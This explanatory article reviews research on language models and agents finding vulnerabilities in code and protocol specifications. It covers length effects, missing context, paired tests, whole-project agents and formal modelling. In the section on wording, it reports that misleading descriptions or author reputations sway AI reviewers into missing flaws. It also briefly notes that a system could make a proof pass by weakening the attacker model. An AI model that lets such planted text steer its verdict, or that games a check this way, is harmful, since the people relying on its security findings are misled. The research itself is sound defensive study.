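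These results are compatible with those of Sovrano and colleagues because the two studies mostly used inputs of different lengths. A 90-line function has roughly 3,600 characters, slightly fewer than the smallest file in the "lost in the end" experiment. At that size, Sovrano and colleagues also found no tendency for wrong answers to cluster near the beginning. Both studies tested GPT-4o, though in different versions, so newer models alone may not explain the difference.

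The scoring also differed. In the function experiment, a model only had to classify the function as vulnerable or not, while Sovrano and colleagues required it to identify the right line. A yes-or-no test can hide a bias toward early lines, since a model still gets credit if it flags a vulnerable function because of a harmless line near the top.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Vulnerability Detection Under Variable Context Windows* (2025) tested ten model families, all from 2024 or earlier, on 140 Java files to see whether correct answers were related to file length. The relationship was statistically significant in 22 of 38 configurations, including every configuration of Gemma and Phi-2. It was not significant in the other 16, including those with GPT-4, Mistral and Mixtral.

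This study provides little evidence on whether long files are harder, because all 140 files were vulnerable. A model that always answered "yes" would get every file right and appear unaffected by length. The test also does not show the direction of a relationship, so some of the 22 configurations may have done better on longer files. Finding no significant relationship in 140 files does not prove that length has no effect.

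The study did find one sign of a capacity limit. File length affected whether Mistral and Mixtral gave a clear verdict when they had a window of 2,048 tokens, but not when they had their full windows of 32,768. The short window may have left too little room for the longer files.

### A few hundred lines of related code

The decline can begin well below the size of a typical source file. For *CTX-Coder*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 vulnerable C and C++ functions, along with functions connected to them by calls. They trained several open-weight models on part of this collection and tested them on the rest, grouped by total length. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. A detection counted only if the model named the right type of flaw.

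| Model | Under 150 lines | 150 to 299 lines | 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 67% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 46% | 36% |
| SecGPT 14B | 75% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| CTX-Coder 10B | 84% | 80% | 59% |

CTX-Coder, the researchers' own model, reads the function it is checking as ordinary text but receives related functions as lists of numbers that represent their content. Extra attention layers let it look up this information without combining all the code into one long text.

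According to the abstract, CTX-Coder's score falls by only 5% as the input gets longer, compared with 25% to 41.5% for other models. Those figures cover only the step from the shortest group of inputs to the middle one. From the shortest group to the longest, CTX-Coder's score falls by 29.5%, about the same as Qwen 2.5 14B's 29.0%. CTX-Coder still has the best score in every group, but its advantage in robustness disappears at 300 lines.

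Three hundred lines is only about 3,000 tokens, so these declines have little to do with window size. Length alone may not explain them either. The longer examples contain more related functions, which separately makes data harder to follow. The proportion of vulnerable code may also differ between groups, which affects F1. GPT-4, tested without training on this collection, scored 15%, 32% and 20% in the three groups, so its results did not fall steadily with length.

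### Fixing bugs with 64,000 tokens of code

An agent can read a lot in total without ever reasoning over much code at once. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text agents accumulate while fixing reported bugs in open-source projects. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that adds each step to one continuous history. GPT-5-nano solved 31 of 100 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 30%.

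The histories generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. Long histories may confuse a model, but harder bugs also take more steps, so a bug's difficulty could explain both the long history and the failure. Raju and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

They therefore tested long input directly, using 64,000-token prompts that contained every file needed for the fix, padded with other code from the project. The models had to write the complete fix in one reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the problems, and GPT-5-nano solved none. Both models can accept prompts of this size, and neither had to search for the right files.

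Length may not be the only reason GPT-5-nano's score fell from 31% to zero. An agent can edit files, run the program and correct its mistakes, while the other test allowed a single attempt in a strict patch format. Many patches failed because they gave wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. Isolating the effect of length would also have required running the single-attempt test with short prompts.

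The two models are small, and larger ones have done better on a similar test. Raju and colleagues cite LongSWE-bench, a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the tasks. Bug fixing also differs from security review because the model receives a description of the problem and doesn't first have to discover that one exists.

### The same kernel flaw in more code

An experiment from May 2025 comes closer to a security review. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a vulnerability there by hand, in which the login code sometimes releases the memory holding a user's details but other code can still use that memory afterwards. An attacker may be able to exploit such a *use-after-free*.

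Heelan first gave o3 the code that handles this kind of login request, the functions that code calls, and the code that sets up and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. The prompt described ksmbd and told the model to look for use-after-free flaws. In 100 runs, o3 found the vulnerability 8 times and concluded 66 times that there was no bug.

He then supplied the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran the model another 100 times. It found the same vulnerability only once. If the true rate were the same for both prompts, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

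If a model finds the flaw in 8% of runs, a team needs nine runs for a better-than-even chance of finding it, compared with 69 runs if the rate is 1%. Each prompt is also longer in the 1% case, so the total input rises nearly thirtyfold, from about 240,000 tokens to 6.9 million.

However, with the larger prompt, o3 also described in some of its reports a similar use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs users off. The smaller prompt did not include that code, so it could not have revealed the flaw. A team that prefers short prompts therefore needs to run enough of them to cover the whole program. The experiment involved one known flaw and a model that is now far behind the best, so its percentages are weak evidence of how current tools perform.

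### What has changed by late 2026

Context windows have grown from about 8,000 tokens in the version of Llama 3 that Sovrano and colleagues tested to a million in the models behind Code-Augur. A large plugin still exceeds a million tokens, but a system that divides the work does not need to fit the whole program into one window.

It is less clear how much models have improved at using long input. None of the position experiments described above included a model released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde, who tested prompts containing material that the model may not need. In one version, they added the project's documentation, configuration and deployment files to their detailed prompt, without selecting what was relevant to security. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities and the average cost of a run.

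| Model | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and project files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 ($108) | 84 ($111) |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 ($20) | 69 ($7) |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 ($71) | 31.5 ($13) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 ($0.22) | 17.5 ($0.25) |

All four models found fewer vulnerabilities with the extra files, and GLM-5.1 found less than half as many. But GLM-5.1 and Composer-2.5 also cost far less to run with the extra files, so they probably did much less work. The files may have led them to stop early, or something else may have differed between the runs. For GPT-5.5 and Gemma, the costs were similar and the declines were small enough to be due to chance. This amount of unneeded material therefore did little or no harm, at least for GPT-5.5.

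Additional material can also help if it is relevant. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the same four models 21 C and C++ files, each with a known vulnerability, and then added information about how the functions call each other. With this information, GPT-5.5 found 15 of the vulnerabilities instead of 14, and Composer-2.5 found 19 instead of 17. The other two models also found one or two more. Each gain is too small to be reliable on its own, but together they suggest that a longer prompt doesn't always make a model worse.

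Because the results depend so much on the model and the task, a team is better off measuring the limits of its own setup. It can take a flaw it has already fixed, put it back at the beginning, middle and end of files of different sizes, and scan each version several times, asking for every flaw, not just one. If the model finds the flaw less often in larger files or at certain positions, splitting the code into shorter parts is likely to help, provided that each part still includes the other functions needed to judge it.

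## Why do models misjudge code that depends on other code?

The same function can be safe in one program and dangerous in another, because the check that protects it may be elsewhere in the program. A model that sees only the function has to guess whether that check exists. Agents that can read the whole project do better, but they still misread rules that span several functions. The wording around the code can also change a model's verdict, even when the code stays the same.

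### A check in the caller

Suppose the shop also has a page for downloading invoices.

```python
 1  def read_invoice(name):
 2      with open("/srv/invoices/" + name) as f:
 3          return f.read()
 4
 5  @app.route("/invoice")
 6  def invoice():
 7      name = request.args.get("file", "")
 8      if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+\.txt", name):
 9          abort(404)
10      return read_invoice(name)
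```

The function `read_invoice` adds a file name to a folder name and returns the file's contents. In a path, two dots mean "one folder up", so the name `../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the invoice folder to the server's list of user accounts. But line 8 rejects any name that isn't a row of digits followed by `.txt`, so a visitor can't pass such a name to line 2. If a programmer deletes lines 8 and 9, visitors can exploit `read_invoice` even though its three lines haven't changed.

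A model that receives only lines 1 to 3 can't determine which case applies. It could correctly and usefully answer that the function is safe only if every caller checks the name, but a benchmark that accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe" forces it to guess. Some reviewers would want the check inside `read_invoice` anyway, because a colleague may later add a second caller and forget the check. That is sensible design advice, but it doesn't show that an attacker can read the file today.

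Access to the whole program doesn't always prevent this mistake. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm that Claude Code raised on the Linux kernel. The function `create_cache` can stop early without releasing memory it has reserved, and Claude Code reported a memory leak. But when `create_cache` fails, its caller jumps to clean-up code that releases the memory.

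### Rules that no single line breaks

Some rules concern a sequence of steps, such as the rule that a C program must release any memory it reserves, whichever path it takes through the code. In a function of the image program ImageMagick, one path returns early after an error, before it reaches the line that releases the memory. Claude Code judged this path safe because of that later release. The reservation, the early return and the release were all within about sixty lines of the same function, so this was a failure of reasoning.

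In another case, a model combined two pieces of code that can't run together. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and any build of Vim contains only one of them. The model matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version. It then reported a flaw on an execution path that can't occur in any build.

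Code can also perform correct operations in the wrong order. Suppose the shop takes payment for a basket and then lets the customer add another item before dispatch. The customer gets that item for free, even though the functions for payment, baskets and dispatch may each work correctly. The code has no dangerous call to search for, so a model has to work out that the basket should have closed at payment.

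The invoice page has the same authorisation flaw as the order page, since line 8 checks the format of the name but not who is requesting the page. To confirm this flaw, a model has to establish that no other code restricts access to the page. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) notes that benchmarks for security agents contain few flaws in business rules like this one. Results on memory errors and injection may therefore overstate how well models handle flaws in business rules.

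### Testing the flaw and its repair together

A paired test gives a model the vulnerable version of some code and the repaired version, normally in separate prompts. The model gets credit only if it calls the first vulnerable and the second safe. This exposes a model that recognises risky-looking code without understanding the flaw, because the two versions often differ by only a line or two. Suppose a model answers "vulnerable" at random with probability $q$, whatever the code. It gets both answers right with probability

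$$q(1-q),$$

which is never more than 25%. A model that always answers "vulnerable" has perfect recall but gets no pair right.

PrimeVul (Ding and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of test well known. Its test set has 435 pairs of nearly identical C and C++ functions. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites its results for two models that are now very old. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 got both versions right in 12.9% of pairs and GPT-3.5 in 6.2%, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable in 54.3% of pairs. A model gets no credit for giving both versions the same answer, which explains how GPT-4 could score below chance.

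PrimeVul showed the models one function at a time. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduced JitVul, which also lets agents look up related functions. JitVul covers 879 CVEs of 91 types and links each affected function to the changes that introduced and fixed the flaw. Agents distinguished vulnerable from safe versions better than models without tools did, but both analysed the two versions inconsistently and sometimes found fault with the checks that made the code safe.

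Training a model for the task doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two collections with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The safe examples were 19,418 repaired versions of those functions in one collection and 19,418 unrelated functions in the other. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-8B, answered "vulnerable".

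| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Unrelated functions | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated functions | Repaired versions | 97% | 94% |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | 72% | 62% |
| Repaired versions, with written reasoning | Repaired versions | 49% | 43% |

Huang and colleagues call this failure the "Semantic Trap". The model does well when the safe code looks different from the vulnerable code and poorly when the two look alike. Training it to write out its reasoning reduced false alarms on repaired code from 62% to 43%, but the model also found fewer flaws. The gap between its detection and false alarm rates shrank from 10 percentage points to 6, so this model flagged less code without getting better at telling the versions apart.

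The 94% is probably too high. Both collections contain the same vulnerable functions, so the model should have flagged about the same share in both tests. The rise from 84% to 97% suggests that it had seen many of these functions during training, which would also make it more likely to flag their nearly identical repaired versions. The pairs in the third row don't have this problem, because Huang and colleagues kept both versions of a function on the same side of the split between training and testing. But wrong labels affect all the rows. The study reports only that label accuracy in its three source datasets exceeds 50%, and no model can score well against labels that are often wrong.

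### Did the benchmarks leave out too much?

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that many poor scores reflect tests that withheld necessary code. In one of their examples, a function that assembles a message from pieces stored the message's length in a number that couldn't go above 65,535, so the program reserved too little memory for long messages. The developers fixed this with a larger number type. GPT-4o still called the repaired function vulnerable, saying that `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, might fail and return nothing. The standard function with a similar name does that, but this project's `erealloc` stops the program when it fails. GPT-4o had not seen the code for `erealloc`.

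To test the objection, the researchers collected 2,000 pairs along with the functions they call, two levels deep, and the relevant type definitions and global variables. This added an average of 13,249 tokens to about 1,574 tokens of function code. They tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. With the functions alone and ordinary scoring, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. With the added context and a new scoring method, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67%. It got both versions right in 37% of pairs, and its precision was close to 80%, but its recall was still only about 50%.

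Not all of this improvement came from the context. If a model flagged repaired code for a reason unrelated to the original flaw, the researchers told it to ignore that issue and try again, up to four times. This is reasonable because the other issue may be real, but a developer would still have to check it. The prompts also marked the statements connected to the known flaw, a hint that nobody has when looking for an unknown one. But the new scoring was stricter in one respect, because it counted a correct "vulnerable" only if the explanation identified the actual flaw.

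The added context also left out the functions that call the code. It included only the functions that the code calls, so it would have shown a model how `erealloc` works, but not the check on line 8 of the invoice page.

Some errors remained even when the models were given the relevant code. The researchers examined 21 repaired functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged but DeepSeek-V3, a related model without built-in reasoning, judged correctly. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the repair in only two of them. In the other 19, it noticed the repair but wrongly considered it insufficient, and in six of those it first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

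### What agents find in whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested tools that have to find the relevant code themselves, using 265 known flaws of eight types (110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java). They compared two general agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with five specialised detectors built around language models and four conventional analysers. They also ran the tools on 24 open-source projects or modules and estimated the *false-discovery rate*, the share of reported findings that are not real flaws. The table shows the agents and some of the other tools.

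| Tool | Recall, C and C++ | Recall, Java | False-discovery rate, C and C++ | False-discovery rate, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2% | not applicable | 95% | not applicable |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | not applicable | 31% of 105 flaws | not applicable | 79% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |
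| SpotBugs | not applicable | 15% | not applicable | 86% |

The agents found far more of the known flaws than the other tools in the table. The next best tool was InferROI, a specialised detector that looks only for unreleased resources in Java and found 66% of those. The agents may have had an unfair advantage, because the known flaws came from public benchmarks and the models' training data could have included some of them.

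On the 24 projects, Codex reported 44 findings, of which 35 counted as real, and Claude Code reported 131, of which 28 did. But Codex itself decided which findings were real, including its own. The researchers checked a sample of 621 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 94%. The sample included up to five accepted and five rejected findings per tool and project, which by my count of the published figures covers everything Codex reported. Bias towards its own findings is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the agents. Codex also made 32 tool calls per finding, compared with 21 for Claude Code, which suggests that it checked each suspicion more thoroughly.

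Across all tools, 63% of the false alarms came from giving code the wrong role, for example by treating harmless data as an untrusted source. Another 15% came from not following data or clean-up steps into other functions. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced nearly a third of all the false alarms, so these totals don't represent the agents well. Of Claude Code's 103 false alarms, 42% involved a wrong role, 19% involved missing code from other functions, 18% involved an overlooked check or clean-up step, and 15% involved a path that the program cannot take.

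### From the entry point to the flaw

A tool can find a flaw without working out how an attacker reaches it. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities, using 184 security advisories for 23 popular open-source projects, all published between November 2025 and April 2026. For these flaws, reviewers recorded 408 paths, each consisting of the place where an outsider can trigger the flaw, the operation where it takes effect, and the steps between them. The agent receives the project and the text of the advisory, so it knows what kind of flaw to look for. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives the agent only the general type of weakness and requires it to find the vulnerable files.

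The hardest group in VulnGym consists of 31 advisories with paths of nine or more steps. Ji and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, located both ends of at least one path for 7 of the 31 advisories. The same model in Claude Code did so for 3. GLM-5.2 did better in Claude Code, with 4 advisories, than in OpenHands, with 2. A single advisory changes the score by about three percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence that one harness suits a model better.

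The agent found the dangerous operation but not the entry point in 80 of the 347 failures, and the entry point but not the operation in only 32. This is probably because a deletion or a database command is often recognisable on its own, while the entry point may be many calls away. Even when Ji and colleagues supplied both the entry point and the operation, the agents recovered only 31% to 54% of the recorded steps between them.

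These scores are much lower than the agents' recall in the project-scale study, but the tests differ in several ways. VulnGym's hard group contains only long paths, and an answer must be within five lines of the recorded location at both ends. An answer can name the right function and still fail such a rule, as the Snyk results showed. A program may also have more than one valid route, so some steps that didn't match may be correct. Finally, Ji and colleagues chose flaws published after the models' training cutoffs and did not test the leading closed models.

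### How wording changes the verdict

Text unrelated to a program's behaviour can also affect the result. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different descriptions around it. They used the 435 PrimeVul pairs and 2,212 vulnerable samples in Java and Python. In some prompts they attributed the code to an experienced security engineer, and in others to a newly hired junior developer. In some they stressed that approving safe code avoids delays, and in others that missing a flaw could lead to a breach.

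The purpose stated in the prompt affected every model. On the C and C++ code, recall (the share of vulnerable samples flagged) was 21 percentage points higher for GPT 5.2 and 14 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the prompt mentioned a breach than when it mentioned delays. On average, mentioning delays lowered recall by 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. Mentioning a breach made almost no difference, perhaps because models already associate security review with that risk.

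The code author's reputation affected the commercial models less. The share of vulnerable samples that Llama 3.3 flagged was 46 percentage points higher when the author was a first-time contributor with a poor record than when the author was an established one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was less than one point. Most models also followed the stated result of an earlier scan.

A suspicious tone seems to make models answer "vulnerable" more often without making them better at telling flawed code from repaired code. False alarms on repaired code rose almost exactly as much as recall did, and precision stayed between 49% and 55% for all eight models. Camarato and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 missed a flaw under the neutral prompt but answered "vulnerable" when the author was a security engineer, and it identified the actual flaw in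 only two of them.

The author's reputation affected models' judgements of flaws that require following a program's state about twice as much as their judgements of flaws with a recognisable pattern (17 points compared with 9). The prompts contained only isolated samples and limited each explanation to ten words, so an agent that can investigate further may judge more consistently.

Huang and colleagues tested seven harmless edits to code, including changed comments, new names and added code that never runs. Together, these edits lowered the F1 score of models trained without written reasoning by 4 to 7 points, while models trained with it lost about one point at most. Those averages don't isolate the effect of comments. Shahriar and colleagues did not change comments inside the code, but they cite other work in which leading models resisted misleading comments.

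The text surrounding a code change is a security problem because the person who submits the change often writes it. In a simulated review tool, false but harmless-looking details about a change made a model miss up to 97% of the flaws it had previously detected, and telling the model to ignore such details didn't solve the problem. It is safer for the harness to withhold the author's name and the description of the change until the model has judged the code.

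### Separating missing information from faulty reasoning

One way to tell the two apart is to supply the missing information and change nothing else. Li, Jiang and colleagues did this with 50 memory leaks in C and C++ code. In one of them, a Linux function reserves memory by calling the project-specific function `nlmsg_new`. Codex and Claude Code both searched the file of more than 17,000 lines, but neither recognised that this call reserves memory, and neither reported the leak.

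The researchers then gave the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory. With the lists, Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks (up from 34), Claude Code found 48 (up from 40) and CodeQL found 28 (up from 3). Most of the agents' misses therefore came from failing to find or recognise information that was already in the project. The experiment measured only recall, so it does not show whether the lists also changed the number of false alarms.

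A newer model doesn't help much if its harness restricts what it can examine. RepoAudit and Codex both ran GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. RepoAudit follows a fixed procedure from predefined starting points, while Codex can search the project freely. IRIS found fewer known Java flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4 (33 versus 43), but its false-discovery rate on real projects fell from 98% to 79%.

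Newer agents can look for the missing code themselves, which is their clearest advance over the models in the original PrimeVul test. When models can't do this, even fairly recent ones may do little better than guess, as the precision of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PrimeVul pairs shows. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may reason better about the code they see.

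A team can apply the same test to a doubtful finding by adding the function's callers and the project's own helper functions to the prompt, then asking again in neutral words. If the model now cites a specific check it had not seen before, missing information probably affected the first verdict. If it still relies on a release that never runs, more context is unlikely to help, and a person or a tool has to check the path.

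## What goes wrong when models read long specifications?

A reviewer can spot some flaws, such as the missing check in the order page, only by knowing what the code is supposed to do. For a protocol, that information is in a specification that can run to hundreds of pages. Models find most of the important passages in these documents, but they also pick out a lot of text that isn't a security requirement. When they turn a protocol description into a formal model, the result can pass automatic checks and still describe a different protocol.

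### Flaws that only a specification reveals

The blockchain network Ethereum runs on several independently written programs that must all follow the same specification. If one program computes a different result from the others, the network can split. In *Beyond Code Reasoning*, Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026) studied 15 flaws that a public audit contest had found in Ethereum programs and libraries. In one flaw, a program calculated which participant would propose the next block. The calculation was correct under the original rules, but a new version of the specification required the program to look up the answer in a stored list. In another flaw, two values were each valid, but the specification required them to be equal.

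Neither flaw is apparent without the specification. Kamba and colleagues themselves judged that detecting any of the 15 flaws required information from the specification. This seems inconsistent with their introduction, which describes the same flaws as recognisable local defects.

### What makes specifications hard to read

Specifications often state a requirement in one section and an exception to it in another. Suppose section 2 of the shop's specification lets customers view only their own orders, and section 9 lets support staff view the orders of any customer with an open support ticket. A model that reads only section 2 would report the support page as a flaw. One that applies section 9 too broadly would accept a page that shows every order to every employee.

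The qualification can also be in a different document. RFC 2136, one of the internet's technical standards, describes how to update records in the domain name system, which translates names into addresses. After an update, the server must advance a serial number. RFC 2136 doesn't specify by how much, but RFC 1982 allows any positive step. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) sent several servers one update containing three changes. BIND and Knot raised the number by one, while Technitium raised it by three. A model that assumed a step of one would wrongly report Technitium as faulty.

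Newer RFCs can also replace parts of older ones. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of the standards that secure internet routing, deals with this by collecting the cross-references to and from each section and recording which sections a later RFC has updated. A model that gets a section without this information may apply a rule that is no longer in force.

Specifications also mix requirements with explanation. Words such as "must" and "shall" mark the requirements, but many requirements concern message formats or compatibility rather than security.

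### Picking out the security goals

*SecGoal* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the sentences that state a protocol's security goals. Its benchmark covers 15 protocols, including TLS 1.3, which secures web traffic, and 5G-AKA, which phones and mobile networks use to authenticate each other. The benchmark's 391 goal statements make up about 2.5% of the text and support 131 formal properties, such as the secrecy of a particular key.

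To create the reference set, language models produced two lists of about 2,000 candidate statements each. Two doctoral researchers reviewed the candidates independently and added 87 goals that the models had missed. A professor then settled the disagreements and added 29 more. Even experts don't fully agree on what counts as a goal. The two researchers had selected 317 and 305 statements, with 263 in common. If the larger selection were scored against the smaller one, it would have a precision of 83% and a recall of 86%.

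The scoring measures precision on statements and recall on properties. In an example from the study, a protocol has six properties and a model extracts eight statements. Five are real goals, so precision is 62.5%. Together they cover five of the six properties, so recall is 83%. Measuring recall this way is more lenient than counting every missed statement, because specifications often state a goal more than once and a model usually needs to find only one of those statements.

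The table shows the averages for five of the models, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Precision, no examples | Precision, with examples | Recall, no examples | Recall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 21% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 24% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 29% | 36% | 94% | 92% |
| GLM-5 | 31% | 36% | 96% | 90% |
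| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 32% | 36% | 94% | 94% |

Without examples, all the large models had a recall of 94% to 98% but a precision of 20% to 32%. At 20%, a person has to discard four statements for every real goal. Picking text at random would give a precision of about 2.5%, so the models did filter the text, but not nearly enough. Precision falls when goals are rare, for the same reason that it falls when flaws are rare. Goals make up 0.9% of the specification of QUIC, another protocol for web traffic, and GPT-5.4's precision on it without examples was 7%. On a short academic protocol where goals make up 17% of the text, the model's precision was 36%.

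The models mostly confused goals with mechanisms and other nearby text. A goal is something the protocol guarantees, such as that an attacker can't force two parties to use a weaker version, while a mechanism is part of how the protocol works, such as which field to send or when to end the connection. TLS 1.3 checks a field called `legacy_version` to keep connections working through intermediate network equipment, but the check looks like protection against weaker versions.

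Models also make the opposite mistake and miss goals that read like mechanisms. The specification of EDHOC, a key-exchange protocol, describes using hashes of the earlier messages to derive keys. The annotators counted this as a goal because it ties the keys to that particular exchange, but none of the models extracted it. If a sentence like this counts as a goal, some of the models' "false" extractions may be defensible too.

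Huang, Li and colleagues gave the models each document in pieces, so a full context window can't explain the low precision. They also switched off the models' optional reasoning modes, so a model that reasons before it answers might do better.

Training on the task helped much more than putting examples in the prompt. The researchers trained the small model Gemma2-9B on ten of the protocols and tested it on the other five. Its precision rose from 24% to 67%, and its recall from 88% to 98%. None of the large prompted models reached a precision of 45% on the same five protocols. The training data contained three non-goal examples for every goal, which worked better than keeping the natural ratio, in which non-goals far outnumber goals. The test was small, with only 41 properties across the five protocols. The trained model missed two of them, and a third of its extractions were still wrong.

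Correct extractions don't guarantee correct formal properties. In a further test on four protocols, experts removed the false extractions before GPT-5.4 translated the rest into formal properties. Only 27% to 58% of these properties, depending on the protocol, matched the reference set. Some of the others were plausible variants of the reference properties, but a person would still have to sort through them.

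### From a description to a formal model

A prover can check a protocol much more thoroughly than a reader can, but someone must first describe the protocol in the prover's language. The prover Tamarin assumes an attacker who controls the network and can read, block and alter messages. It tries either to prove a property, such as the secrecy of a key, or to find an attack that violates it.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, add a human check between the protocol description and Tamarin. A language model first uses the description to fill in a structured form, called an intermediate representation. The form lists the messages, who creates each secret value, what each side checks, which properties Tamarin should prove and which keys an attacker might steal. The model supports each entry with a quotation from the description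 where possible, and otherwise marks it as inferred or assumed.

The software then ranks the entries for review. It gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for evidence ($e$), for consistency with the other entries ($c$) and for how much a mistake would affect the result ($s$). The priority is

$$\max(1-e,\;1-c)\times s.$$

An entry with a direct quotation and no conflicts has a priority of zero. If the quotation is clear ($e=1$) but the entry partly conflicts with another ($c=0.4$) and a mistake would matter a lot ($s=0.9$), the priority is 0.54.

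A person then confirms or corrects the entries, or accepts them as assumptions. The system generates a formal model from the reviewed form, in a language called SAPIC+, and runs Tamarin on it. It may repair syntax errors automatically, but it must send any change to the protocol's meaning back to the person. Without this rule, the system could make a proof succeed by weakening the attacker.

### A valid proof about the wrong protocol

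Tamarin checks the formal model it receives and has no access to the original description. In the description of KEMTLS, a variant of TLS, the server sends its certificate in the same "flight" (a group of messages sent together) as its first message, ServerHello. The language model took this to mean that the certificate's public key was part of ServerHello, which is unencrypted. The certificate is actually a separate message, which the server encrypts with a key derived from ServerHello. A formal model built on this misreading could compile, but any proof would be about a protocol that reveals the public key too early.

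The ranking only partly exposed the mistake. The combined message received a high evidence score because every part of it appeared in the description. But the interface flagged the related checks, which had no supporting quotation, and this led the reviewer to separate the two messages. Tamarin then gave the expected result for all five properties.

Li, Cai and colleagues tested four language models on 18 protocols. The last column shows the number of corrections made to the form before the system generated the formal model.

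| Language model | Formal models Tamarin accepted | Formal models with the expected results | Average corrections per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 90.1 |

GPT-4o and Llama failed almost completely even though they started from corrected forms, so review couldn't make up for their weakness in writing formal models. GPT-5.5 needed only 12 corrections, 11 of them for KEMTLS. A reviewer also has to read the correct entries, so the number of corrections understates the work.

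GPT-5.5's 14 successes should be treated with some caution. The researchers compared its formal models with ones that experts had written by hand, and the F1 scores for agreement were 71% on where values come from, 66% on cryptographic operations, 56% on message structure and 48% on the checks each side performs. Equally valid ways of writing a model would also lower these scores, but some of the differences were serious. In the EDHOC model, a single process created both sides' messages and verified its own signature without receiving anything from the network in between, so the attacker could not tamper with that exchange. The model of SSH, a protocol for remote login, had a similar fault and left out most of the user's login.

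Both models count among the 14 successes, and the reviewers corrected neither form. Either they missed the problem or it arose later, when the system generated the formal model from the form. Li, Cai and colleagues haven't proved that this translation preserves the form's meaning, so a person needs to check the finished model too.

Language models can also depart from a specification when they write test programs. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026), a language model wrote scripts to test software against a standard for RSA encryption and signatures. Of these scripts, 99.8% ran, but 82.5% departed from the format description given to the model. Some of the descriptions contradicted themselves, so no script could have followed those exactly. The scripts still reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of violation.

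### Comparing code with a standard

A model can also look for places where a program doesn't follow its specification. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* on six open-source protocol implementations, whose RFCs range from 19 to 54 pages. Their agent takes one section of the RFC at a time, finds the relevant functions and looks up related code until it can decide whether the program complies. It then reviews its own report. Working in small steps like this also helps in ordinary code analysis.

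One bug was in an implementation of Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network. When a router loses every usable route to a destination but still stores some unusable ones, the RFC requires it to request newer information from its neighbours. The program never checked for the unusable routes, so it could lose the connection permanently. No single line was faulty, and the program did not crash.

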